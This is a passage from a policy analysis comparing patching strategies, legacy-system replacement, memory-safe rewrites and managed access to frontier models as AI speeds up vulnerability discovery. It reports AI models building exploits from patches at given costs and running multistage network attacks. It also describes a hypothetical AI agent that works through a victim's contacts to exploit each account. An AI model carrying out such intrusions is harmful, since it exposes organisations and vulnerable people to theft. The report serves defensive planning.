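| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and compromise check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and compromise check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and compromise check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
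| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

If total control counts as a yes, three or more yes answers always mean a three-day deadline. The agency never has more than 14 days to fix a flaw in the catalog. "Next major upgrade" means the agency can leave the flaw until the machine's next scheduled upgrade or rebuild, with no fixed deadline.

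The full directive, which appears in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, sets deadlines in calendar days, starting when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on a machine, whichever comes first. If the agency later takes the machine off the internet, the machine no longer counts as exposed and the agency may get more time. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, the agency gets less time.

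In three of the sixteen cases, the agency's three days must also cover checking whether an attacker got in before the repair, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, CISA recommends that staff decide within two hours of a KEV listing whether they need to investigate. By the end of the first day, they should have saved the contents of the machine's memory, which would be lost when it powers off, and then installed the patch. They should spend the second day looking for signs of an intruder and report by the end of the third.

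### Two flaws and two deadlines

Compliance Hub Wiki (2026) describes two old flaws that show how the table works. One of them, CVE-2019-1068, lets an attacker run code remotely on Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Attackers have exploited this flaw, and it gives them total control. If anyone can reach the database server from the internet, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check for a compromise, whether or not the attack can be automated.

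CVE-2015-3246 is in libuser, a Linux library for managing user accounts. An attacker can use it only if they are already on the machine. On an internal server the flaw is exploited but not exposed, and an attacker can't automate the whole attack because they first need some other way in. The agency therefore has 14 days to fix it, whether the flaw gives total or partial control. CISA gave this flaw two weeks and the other one three days. Under the 2021 directive's default rule, both would have had six months because of their age.

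The required response depends on the machine as well as the flaw. If the libuser flaw were on a public web server and gave total control, the table would require a repair within three days and a compromise check, even though an outsider couldn't use the flaw directly. This strictness makes sense because attackers often get a foothold through one flaw and use another to take over the machine. In explaining the 2021 directive, CISA said that some of the most damaging attacks combined several flaws, including some rated medium or low.

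The same point counts against the bottom rows of the table. An unexploited flaw on an internal machine may stay unpatched for years until the next upgrade, and it may be what an intruder needs for the second step. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust made a related criticism to SecurityWeek. He agrees with dropping CVSS as the main guide, but says the table rates how badly one flaw damages one component, but not whether that component leads to accounts with high privileges. He would also remove unneeded privileges, so that a break-in gives an intruder no further access.

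### Who has to comply, and whether they can

The deadlines bind federal civilian agencies from 7 December 2026, so no compliance results exist yet. They don't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. They bind contractors only if their contracts include them, but agencies have to review those contracts and decide what to change.

The directive affects cloud companies through FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. A company that isn't ready by then has until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan, which all agencies will hear about, or it loses its certification. This gives companies that sell to the government a much stronger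 reason to comply than the 2021 directive gave agencies.

CISA argues that the short deadlines are realistic because they apply to so few flaws. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Chris Butera, the official in charge, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet that deadline. He said this despite severe cuts to agencies' budgets and staff.

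Tod Beardsley, who ran the KEV section at CISA and co-wrote its 2023 results, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days. Writing for his new employer, runZero, he noted that CISA had given only 31 KEV flaws a three-day deadline by the day it issued the directive, and said he expected many more. One per cent of a large agency's flaws may still be thousands of repairs. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also warned that the information on automation and control may be incomplete, and that CISA's guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch.

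Deciding whether a machine is exposed is also harder than it looks. Beardsley gives the example of a firewall with a newly discovered flaw that could make it let all traffic through. If nobody has been seen attacking the firewall, it isn't obvious whether an agency should still count the machines behind it as internal or start counting them as exposed.

### If ignored flaws become worth using

Selective patching assumes that attackers will keep ignoring most of the flaws they ignore now. People who want to patch more of the backlog expect attackers to start exploiting those flaws once AI makes it cheap.

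Data from the first half of 2026 show little sign of this yet. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, or 30%, had been public for more than a year, down from 320 of 884, or 36%, in 2025. If AI were sending attackers back to flaws they had once passed over, that share should have grown. Attackers also showed no special interest in flaws that researchers had found with AI. VulnCheck reports that they had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Rapid7, which uses a narrower count, found that the number of newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40 in the second quarter while disclosures rose quickly.

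There is also some evidence that the effort of writing exploits was never the only limit on attacks. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* covers 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, of which 19%, or about 4,100, already had public or working exploit code. Flashpoint saw attackers using 239 flaws in that period. Even if all 239 had ready-made exploits, Flashpoint saw no attacks on about 94% of the flaws that did. Perhaps the software was too rare, or the access wasn't worth having. But attackers also had to find victims and turn each break-in into money, and agents could reduce that effort too.

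The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of published flaws has risen sharply, so an organisation that fixes only the exploited ones now has a longer list. VulnCheck added 868 exploited flaws to its catalog between the end of June and mid-November, at more than twice the daily rate of the first half. CISA's catalog also seems to have grown faster. Flashpoint counts 82 additions to it in the first half, only about a quarter of the year's total by late November. Better detection or late records of old attacks may explain some of the increase.

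The share of flaws that attackers use also doesn't measure the number of victims. If agents used the same hundred flaws against a thousand times as many companies, the share would stay the same, and selective patching would still be the right response because those flaws would already be on the list to fix. The case for selective patching weakens only if attackers exploit many more flaws. The first half of 2026 is too early to rule that out, because Anthropic was still restricting access to its strongest model for finding bugs.

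Another drawback of waiting for evidence of exploitation is that someone has to suffer the first attack. The median time from a flaw's publication to such evidence fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

CISA's table partly avoids this problem, because half of it covers flaws that aren't in the catalog. An agency has three days to fix an unexploited flaw if the affected machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and the flaw gives total control. Including automation in the table also gives CISA a way to respond to AI. If an AI agent can reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, the flaw should be reclassified as automatable, which shortens the deadline without a change to the directive. For unexploited flaws on exposed machines, the deadline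 drops from 60 days to 14, or from 14 to 3.

This works only if CISA updates its answers as models improve. The directive tells CISA to reassess the deadlines every year and to keep studying whether new technology calls for shorter ones, but a flaw rated years ago could easily keep its old answer. FedRAMP's more cautious rules tell cloud companies to assume that attackers can automate every exploit unless the companies have evidence otherwise.

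If federal agencies made the same assumption, no repair could wait for the next upgrade. The table allows that delay in only two cases, both of which require a "no" on automation, and a "yes" would give each a 60-day deadline. At the agency that CISA studied, the 60% of flaws that staff could have put off would all be due within 60 days, which would eliminate most of the labour savings CISA hoped for. Selective patching would then differ from clearing the backlog mainly in the order of repairs.

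## The case for replacing old systems and removing whole classes of flaws

Clearing the whole backlog and patching selectively both mean repairing flaws one at a time. In July 2026 the security engineer Alex Gaynor argued in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that this approach fails once AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. Software teams then fix whichever flaws they happen to reach and hope attackers miss the rest. Gaynor would rather change the software so that programmers can't keep making the same kind of mistake. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, whose models have found many of the new flaws.

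Auditors and cybersecurity agencies take a similar view of legacy systems, which they want owners to replace.

### Fixing a kind of mistake once

Gaynor once helped a team that maintained an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines. The code built its database queries by joining pieces of text, including text from visitors to the site. The database couldn't distinguish the programmer's instructions from a visitor's text, a flaw that security engineers call SQL injection. Every query in the application had it. This flaw and a similar one in how the application built its web pages accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerabilities.

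The team added a single function that takes the query and the visitor's text separately and handles both safely. They moved every query to the new function, often by search and replace, instead of reviewing the queries one at a time. They also set up an automatic check that rejects any code that contacts the database another way. Within a week or two they had fixed thousands of vulnerabilities, and the check kept them from coming back.

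Gaynor thinks the same approach would work for many other flaws. By his count, six of the ten leading causes of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025 have a systemic fix, including all of the top three. He is counting categories, using his own judgement of what makers could change. The count doesn't measure how many attacks such fixes would have stopped, or how much work each would take. He accepts that some flaws have no neat systemic fix, but says better tools can make nearly all of them less likely to recur.

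Even an overloaded team can end up with fewer open flaws if it pauses repairs to make a big technical change. Suppose AI tools report 50 flaws a month in a program, 30 of them of one kind, and the team can repair 20. If the team repairs flaws one by one, 120 are open after four months and 360 after a year. If it instead works only on removing the common kind for the first four months, 200 are open just before the change takes effect. The change then closes 120 of them at once. After that, the team can keep up with the 20 other flaws that arrive each month, so it ends the year with 80 open.

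Gaynor answers the objection in much the same way. He concedes that individual repairs will be slower for a while and advises teams to deliver the larger change in useful stages. In the example, users are worse off for four months. If the change took a year, 600 flaws would be open just before it was finished, compared with 360 under the old routine. That would be a bad trade-off for anyone who expects capable agents to spread during that year.

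The example is also limited because Gaynor's team could update its own application, while customers of a commercial software company have to install the improved version themselves.

### Memory safety and the Great Refactor

The most ambitious plans to remove a whole class of flaws target memory errors. Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in C and C++, languages that let a program read and write memory with few checks. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and then copies in 150, the extra 50 overwrite whatever is stored next to them. A program can also keep using a piece of memory after giving it up, when something else may already be stored there. Attackers can use such errors to steal data or take control of a machine. Heartbleed, an error of this type, let outsiders read private data and encryption keys from a server's memory.

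Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Rust, the best known of them for this kind of work, has strict rules about how a program may use memory. Its compiler, the tool that turns written code into a working program, rejects code that breaks those rules.

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust. Their plan, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aims to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030. A temporary non-profit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers. One such candidate is dnsmasq, a networking tool in most versions of Linux and many home routers, which had one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory flaws in it in 2017. The chosen libraries would also need enough tests to show whether the Rust version behaves like the original.

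The budget is $98.15 million over five years, or about a dollar per line of code. Staff account for $69.9 million, grants to maintainers for $10 million, and AI services for only $5 million. The request to the US government is $100 million in the summary but $50 million to $75 million in the detailed recommendations, which also call for industry to provide 30% to 40% of the total.

Staff cost so much more than AI because people have to check the translations, which Bradley and Sastry think already takes longer than producing them. They budget for 15 Rust engineers to do this. To check 100 million lines in five years, each engineer would have to review more than 5,000 lines every working day, which is too fast to review security-critical code properly. The plan therefore depends on automatic tests that compare the old and new versions, with people looking closely at only a small part of the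 code.

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that each repair costs $3,000. On these assumptions, a flaw costs about $27,000 on average. For the savings to reach $2 billion, the 100 million lines would have to contain roughly 74,000 memory-safety flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines. That rate is plausible for old C code, but it is a guess. The average cost of an incident is almost as uncertain, because a single attack such as WannaCry can cost billions.

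Bradley and Sastry cite a 2020 post on Gaynor's website for the 70% figure, so their proposal isn't independent of his argument. The figure applies to code written in C and C++, although people often repeat it as a figure for all software. The flaw that let attackers into Equifax and the serious 2021 flaw in Log4j were both in Java programs, and Java already prevents most memory errors. Bradley and Sastry use the Log4j flaw to illustrate how few people maintain important libraries, but they acknowledge that it had nothing to do with memory.

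There is better evidence that the method works when a company applies it patiently. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system over six years. Wallach (2026) describes how Google rewrote sensitive parts of Android in Rust over several years, in a keynote at the NDSS security conference. Memory-safety flaws became much rarer but did not disappear. He also cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of older software would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. That is about a thousand times the Great Refactor's budget per line. At that price, the project's 100 million lines would cost $100 billion.

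A different approach would leave the C code mostly as it is and change the processor. CHERI, a processor design, attaches limits to a program's references to memory and blocks any access outside those limits. The British government is backing it, and a spokesperson said it could prevent up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks (Dunton, 2025, *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*). That figure sounds too optimistic, because many common attacks rely on stolen passwords or on tricking employees. CHERI also needs new processors, so it can't protect the computers that organisations already own.

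### Government systems too old to patch

The argument for replacement is more convincing for legacy systems, because they often cannot be patched. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems that most needed modernising. They named 69, which GAO ranked by 16 characteristics, including age, cost and security risk. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) describes the 11 with the worst scores, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Seven had known vulnerabilities, and four ran on unsupported hardware or software. The Environmental Protection Agency's system had known vulnerabilities that the agency could not fix without modernising it.

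Eight of the 11 systems also used outdated programming languages, which make a system harder to repair, though they are not security flaws in themselves. Both of the Treasury's systems use COBOL and assembly language, and fewer and fewer people know how to maintain them.

British auditors found a similar problem and worse records. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Departments rated 63 of them red, meaning that serious operational or security problems were likely and would do a lot of damage. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. Dunton reports that 28 public bodies had identified 319 legacy systems by January 2025. The increase probably reflects better counting more than a sudden rise in neglect. The science and technology department told MPs that it still didn't know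 the total, and 15% of the organisations it asked could not describe their own legacy systems.

In 2022 the British government set a target for every government organisation to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) says this is "not achievable" by that date. The plan estimates that 28% of the government's technology is legacy technology and attributes this to years of underinvestment. The government had also promised more complete data on legacy technology by June 2026, but in May it moved the date to the autumn, according to its progress page, *Understanding our digital systems*.

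Keeping old systems running uses money that could go toward replacing them. US agencies report spending about 80% of their combined IT budget of more than $100 billion a year on operating and maintaining existing systems. The British government estimated that it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget in 2019 on keeping legacy systems running. Replacing these systems would eliminate some of that spending, but departments would first have to pay for both the old and new systems for several years.

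### Why hospital and industrial equipment stays unpatched

A hospital scanner or infusion pump is much harder to update than an office computer. The hardware can last 10 to 30 years, but its software becomes obsolete much sooner, according to the opening statement at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (2025). Replacing equipment that still works is expensive and disruptive, especially for small and rural hospitals, so they keep using it, often after its maker has stopped supporting the software.

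The FBI said in 2022 that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. This commonly cited figure came from a security company, dates from January of that year, and covers other connected equipment as well as medical devices. Nobody has a better figure, and Christian Dameff, a doctor who studies hospital cybersecurity, told a hearing that no national or regional inventory of legacy medical devices exists, as the trade publication HIPAA Journal reported.

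A hospital that knows about a flaw usually can't fix it alone. Many devices run specialised software that only the maker can update, so the hospital has to wait, as GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) explains. The maker also has reasons to delay. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) notes that some updates trigger reporting duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and that changing the software may require a new application for approval. There is a good reason for these rules, since a faulty update to an infusion pump could harm a patient, but they also make each patch more expensive.

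Congress tightened the law in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must have a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, keep patches available and list each device's software components. The list should help hospitals check whether a device contains a faulty library, such as the one that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

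These duties don't apply to applications that makers submitted before 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A scanner whose maker applied in February 2023 could stay in use into the 2040s without ever being subject to section 524B. An older device becomes subject to it if the maker changes the device in a way that needs a new FDA review. That rule may discourage some makers from improving old products, although the FDA can still take action against a maker that doesn't fix a vulnerability. Morgan Lewis notes that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how legacy devices could comply. The guidance that replaced it, FDA (2026), again concentrates on design, labelling and the documents that makers submit before selling a device.

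Hospitals have so far suffered less from these flaws than one might expect from the 53% figure. GAO reported in 2023 that available data on hospital incidents did not show that attackers commonly got in through medical devices. Attacks on the devices have happened, and the WannaCry outbreak affected products from at least two makers. But a hospital that spent its whole security budget on new medical scanners in 2023 would probably have left its most likely points of entry open. Devices might become a more common way in if AI agents make unusual equipment easier to attack.

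Industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and production lines, have many of the same problems. A factory or water company may have to stop its machinery to install an update, and it may have only a few planned shutdowns. Engineers also worry that an update will break a process that has worked for years. Bradley and Sastry mention this fear, along with compatibility problems and inertia, as reasons why critical infrastructure runs outdated software. If the controller's manufacturer has closed, as some had by the time of Heartbleed, there may be no update to install.

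### Removing unsupported edge devices

The US government has had a better opportunity to force the replacement of edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and the gateways through which staff log in from home. These sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so outsiders can reach any flaws left unpatched when the maker ends support. Government-backed hackers use such devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data, according to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also signed.

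In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders federal civilian agencies to get rid of them. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable:

- **At once:** update any device that the maker still supports but that runs outdated software, unless the update would break an essential function.
- **Within three months:** list every device that appears on CISA's list of unsupported products.
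- **Within 12 months:** remove and replace devices whose support had already ended.
- **Within 18 months:** remove all other unsupported edge devices that the agency has identified.
- **Within 24 months:** set up a continuous search for devices that are about to lose support.

CISA doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and the White House budget office track their progress. The first removals are due in February 2027, so it is too early to say how well the order has worked. Officials urged other organisations to do the same, but the directive gives them no power to require it. In the announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*, CISA's acting director said that unsupported devices "should never remain on enterprise networks", but the deadlines cover only edge devices.

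This limit makes the order much easier to carry out. Firewalls are standard products that several companies sell, and an agency can usually replace one without rewriting its own software. Agencies can act even faster in an emergency. After attackers targeted certain Cisco firewalls, CISA's *ED 25-03* ordered agencies to find all of them, check them for signs of a break-in and disconnect any that had lost support. But a system that processes tax returns is much harder to disconnect than a spare firewall.

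### Isolation where replacement has to wait

An owner who can't replace or patch a system can still make it harder to reach. A hospital might put an old scanner on a separate section of its network and allow only two connections, one to receive the appointment list and one to send images to the archive. An attacker who takes over a receptionist's computer then can't reach the scanner from it. The scanner still has the flaw, but the attacker would have to take over the appointment system or the archive first.

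This usually costs much less than a new scanner and needs no new software from the maker. It does need someone who knows every connection the device uses, because blocking one by mistake could delay treatment. A hospital that cut off all its old monitors would also lose connections that benefit patients. GAO notes that nurses can watch the vital signs of several patients from one place, and that monitors can send readings straight into medical records.

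Hospitals have asked for help securing older medical devices for years. The American Hospital Association told Congress that manufacturers should put security protections around these devices, add monitoring where possible and keep supplying patches (AHA, 2018). It also wanted the FDA to make clear that these measures were mandatory.

The National Audit Office found that the British government had no detailed assessment of how well departments had separated legacy systems from the rest of their networks. A department may therefore believe that it has isolated an old database when a forgotten connection still leads to it. The government's inspection scheme left legacy systems out because many of its recommended controls don't work on them. The action plan also says that modern security measures often can't protect these systems.

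Isolation makes little sense for edge devices, because they have to be exposed to the internet to do their job. If an edge device can't be replaced immediately, CISA advises installing the last software version its maker released. This fixes the flaws known when that version came out, but not any found later.

### Whether replacement can happen in time

People who want to clear the backlog before capable agents spread may have only a year or two. Anthropic's reported estimate was that models comparable to Mythos would be public by October 2027 at the latest. Very few large replacement projects will finish by then. GAO's 11 systems had the following completion dates in July 2025:

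| Agency | Age of system in years | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 30 | September 2026 |
| Interior | 23 | August 2027 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | December 2028 |
| Transportation | 31 | 2030 |
| Agriculture | 41 | 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | Dates for part of the work |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury (two systems) | 59 and 51 | Dates for part of the work |
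| Defense | 60 | No plan |
| Energy | 25 | No plan |

Agencies planned to finish modernising only two of the 11 systems before October 2027, and even those dates may be optimistic. Of the ten critical systems GAO named in 2019, agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025, and four of the other seven were among the 11. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring agencies to write proper modernisation plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

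Supporters of replacement can reply that these projects date from a time when people had to rewrite old code by hand. AI has made rewriting much cheaper. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a programme called TRACTOR, which aims to translate C into Rust automatically and as well as a skilled programmer would. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes an experimental translator that the company built for the programme and has released the code for. The translator relies on language models because no conventional tool can yet turn every C program into safe Rust.

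Estimates of what these tools can do have quickly gone out of date. *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, daily.dev's summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reported that AI could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with human oversight. Anthropic has since used AI to rewrite Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in Rust. The older version was written mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as they do in C. The developers added about a million lines of Rust in a single change, according to a press report quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*.

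Bun shows that AI can rewrite a large program that people use, but it is weaker evidence of how safe the result is. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections of code, so the benefit depends partly on how much of the new code does this. Logic errors can also survive a perfect translation. One sceptic in the forum asked who would fix the bugs, a fair question when a million lines arrived at once. Anthropic also controlled Bun and could decide to switch. Under the Great Refactor, an outside non-profit would have to persuade volunteers to accept code in a language they may not know.

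Microsoft engineers have set an even more ambitious goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Galen Hunt, who leads the work, later said it was a research project, not a plan to rewrite Windows, according to SoftwareSeni's *Microsoft's Billion Line Rust Rewrite*. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. He worries that executives will delay their own modernisation while waiting for such tools. The Great Refactor still needed to raise its $100 million when IEEE Spectrum wrote about it.

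Cheaper code would help some owners much more than others. The Treasury could use AI to explain and rewrite its COBOL if it has the source code and can test the new system against the old one. It would still have to move decades of records and keep collecting taxes during the change. A hospital normally doesn't have the source code for its scanner. If the manufacturer has closed or refuses to rewrite the software, the hospital has to buy a new scanner, and its price wouldn't fall much even if AI could write Rust for a dollar a line.

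## The case for putting other defences first

A hospital that can't afford a new scanner still has a security budget, which it doesn't have to spend on known flaws. Some people would rather it prepared for flaws nobody has published yet. Others would start with its staff and their passwords. A third proposal is for AI companies to keep their most dangerous models away from attackers, which would require nothing of the hospital.

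### Flaws that nobody has published

An organisation that installs every patch on the day it comes out still runs software with undiscovered flaws, and AI models have become good at finding them. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024. Reported finds were in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, alone found more than 500.

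Two months later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's next model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and had a working exploit by morning. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and installing patches could not have closed it because no patch existed.

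In October 2026 website owners also faced attempts to exploit flaws before they had a patch to install. The two critical flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found them before attackers did. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) says the finders had planned to publish the details together with a patch, but the details leaked early. The first attack attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patch.

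The rest of the incident supports faster patching. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attacks did not begin until shortly after the patch came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Owners who installed the patch immediately probably avoided most of the attempts.

### Why a new flaw costs attackers more

People who favour fixing known flaws reply that this makes attacks more expensive, though not impossible. An attacker has to find a new flaw before using it, but the patch for a known flaw is "a roadmap to the bug", as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) put it in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave Mythos 21 published Windows patches, and it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. Many older flaws cost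 attackers even less to exploit, because someone has already published the code.

Searching for new flaws is less predictable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, but the most serious one only let an attacker crash a machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000, and the flaw the researchers describe in detail would be hard to exploit.

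The comparison is rough because OpenBSD and FFmpeg are among the most carefully checked programs in the world, and a clinic's appointment software probably has flaws that are much easier to find. The $20,000 also covered several dozen findings, so each cost only a few hundred dollars. The difference in price could deter a casual criminal, but it wouldn't stop a government or a rich gang.

Closing known flaws also deters attackers less when many organisations use the program, because attackers can spread the cost of finding a new flaw across more targets. Suppose owners have closed every known flaw in a program, so a gang has to spend $20,000 to find and exploit a new one. If 10,000 organisations use the program, that is $2 per target, which is too little to deter the gang. If only 20 clinics use it, the cost is $1,000 per target, and the gang may not bother.

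Fast patching also limits how long a gang can profit from a new flaw in popular software. Once the gang uses the flaw widely, someone is likely to notice, and the maker releases a patch. The gang then has only until owners install the patch to earn back its $20,000, which gives it a year if they take that long.

Defenders may also find most of the new flaws first. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers can rely only on flaws they have found and defenders haven't. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and each side searches independently and finds 10. On average, they will have only one in common, which leaves attackers with nine. If AI lets defenders find 80, attackers are left with two. They may have even fewer if both sides use the same model, because it will tend to find the same flaws for both.

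Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos and earlier tools have found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. But because each patch reveals the flaw it fixes, he expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult for anyone who patches slowly, even if defenders win in the long run. If he is right, finding new flaws makes installing patches more important.

### People and passwords

In June 2026 attackers used an old login credential to get into Klue, a business intelligence platform. They stole the digital keys that connected Klue to its customers' other services, then took data from the Salesforce accounts of at least five security companies (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). Those companies could not have prevented the theft by patching their own computers.

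In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers use the easiest method that gets them what they want. Usually that means phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links), trying stolen passwords on other sites, or exploiting a known flaw. Few attackers are held back by a shortage of new flaws, so he doubts that AI's ability to find them will cause a huge increase in attacks. This is a good argument against prioritising defences against new flaws, but a weaker one against patching, because the easy methods he lists include exploiting known flaws.

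When GPT-4 was still a leading model, an article in Lawfare called AI-written deception the greatest near-term cyber threat from AI. Fred Heiding and his colleagues later tested phishing emails on 101 people in four groups. Only 12% clicked the link in generic phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for emails produced entirely by AI. A criminal can now send expert-quality messages without paying an expert. Each group had only about 25 people, so these figures are imprecise, but a gap as large as the one between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be chance.

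Saxe replies that chatbots, cloned voices and fake videos are already almost free, and that the predicted surge in attacks hasn't happened. One of his readers disagreed, citing FBI figures in which reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average of about 38% a year. But the period includes almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and the total includes scams in which nobody broke into a computer, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed.

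People who put deception first also worry about what an intruder does once inside. A human thief with access to one engineer's laptop may take whatever is easy to sell and move on. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant warned that an AI agent could work out which of the victim's friends and colleagues have valuable access, go after each of them, and choose the most profitable use of every account. Chauvin expects something similar. He thinks AI-run intrusions could increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and may remain a problem long after new software flaws become scarce.

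The forum argument for giving these threats priority is that they have no obvious solution. Large software makers, by contrast, have the resources to patch ten or even a hundred times as often for a while. The lack of a solution is a good reason to fund research, but not a basis for deciding how a hospital should spend its budget, since money spent on a problem without a solution may achieve very little.

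Partial solutions exist. A second login step makes a stolen password less useful, and an employer can limit how much damage one deceived employee can do. *Security complacency meets frontier AI* adds that many scams depend on insecure technology, such as phone systems that don't verify who is calling, so some of this "human" weakness has a technical fix.

According to the same forum argument, attackers' faster use of new patches to develop exploits is a lasting loss for defence. Even if serious new flaws became as rare as they were in 2025, attackers could exploit each one as soon as an open-source project published its fix. Known flaws also help intruders who got in by other means, since someone who tricks a receptionist may need an unpatched internal server to go further. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier quotes an Anthropic blog post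 reporting that Claude models could complete multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines using only standard tools. Anthropic took this as a reason to patch known vulnerabilities promptly.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

A patch protects the system it is installed on. Keeping a dangerous model from attackers makes every system safer, including forgotten servers and scanners that nobody can update. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls this approach managed access. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, known as Project Glasswing, is one example, and OpenAI offers its cybersecurity models to approved defenders in tiers. In September OpenAI said that only a limited group of testers would get the full hacking ability of its new Astra model (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

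Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but admit that it delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check what AI companies say about their models, and leaves many defenders out. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects mainly to the exclusion of defenders. Glasswing started with about 50 organisations and grew to 200, but everyone else had to defend themselves without Mythos. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, in an order it later revoked, all users lost access for a time, including American defenders.

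R Street would give everyone access to AI models. It argues that a bank would have an advantage over a thief with the same model because the bank can search its own source code directly. This is true for a bank that writes its own software, but a clinic that buys all its software would have to wait for its suppliers to search it.

Critics also doubt that the limits keep much from attackers. R Street cites the security startup Aisle, which found that small open-weight models could spot some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* disputes how far that result holds. Aisle had shown the models the relevant code, and spotting a flaw there is easier than finding it in a whole program. But by October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had matched Mythos, less than six months after Anthropic announced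 it.
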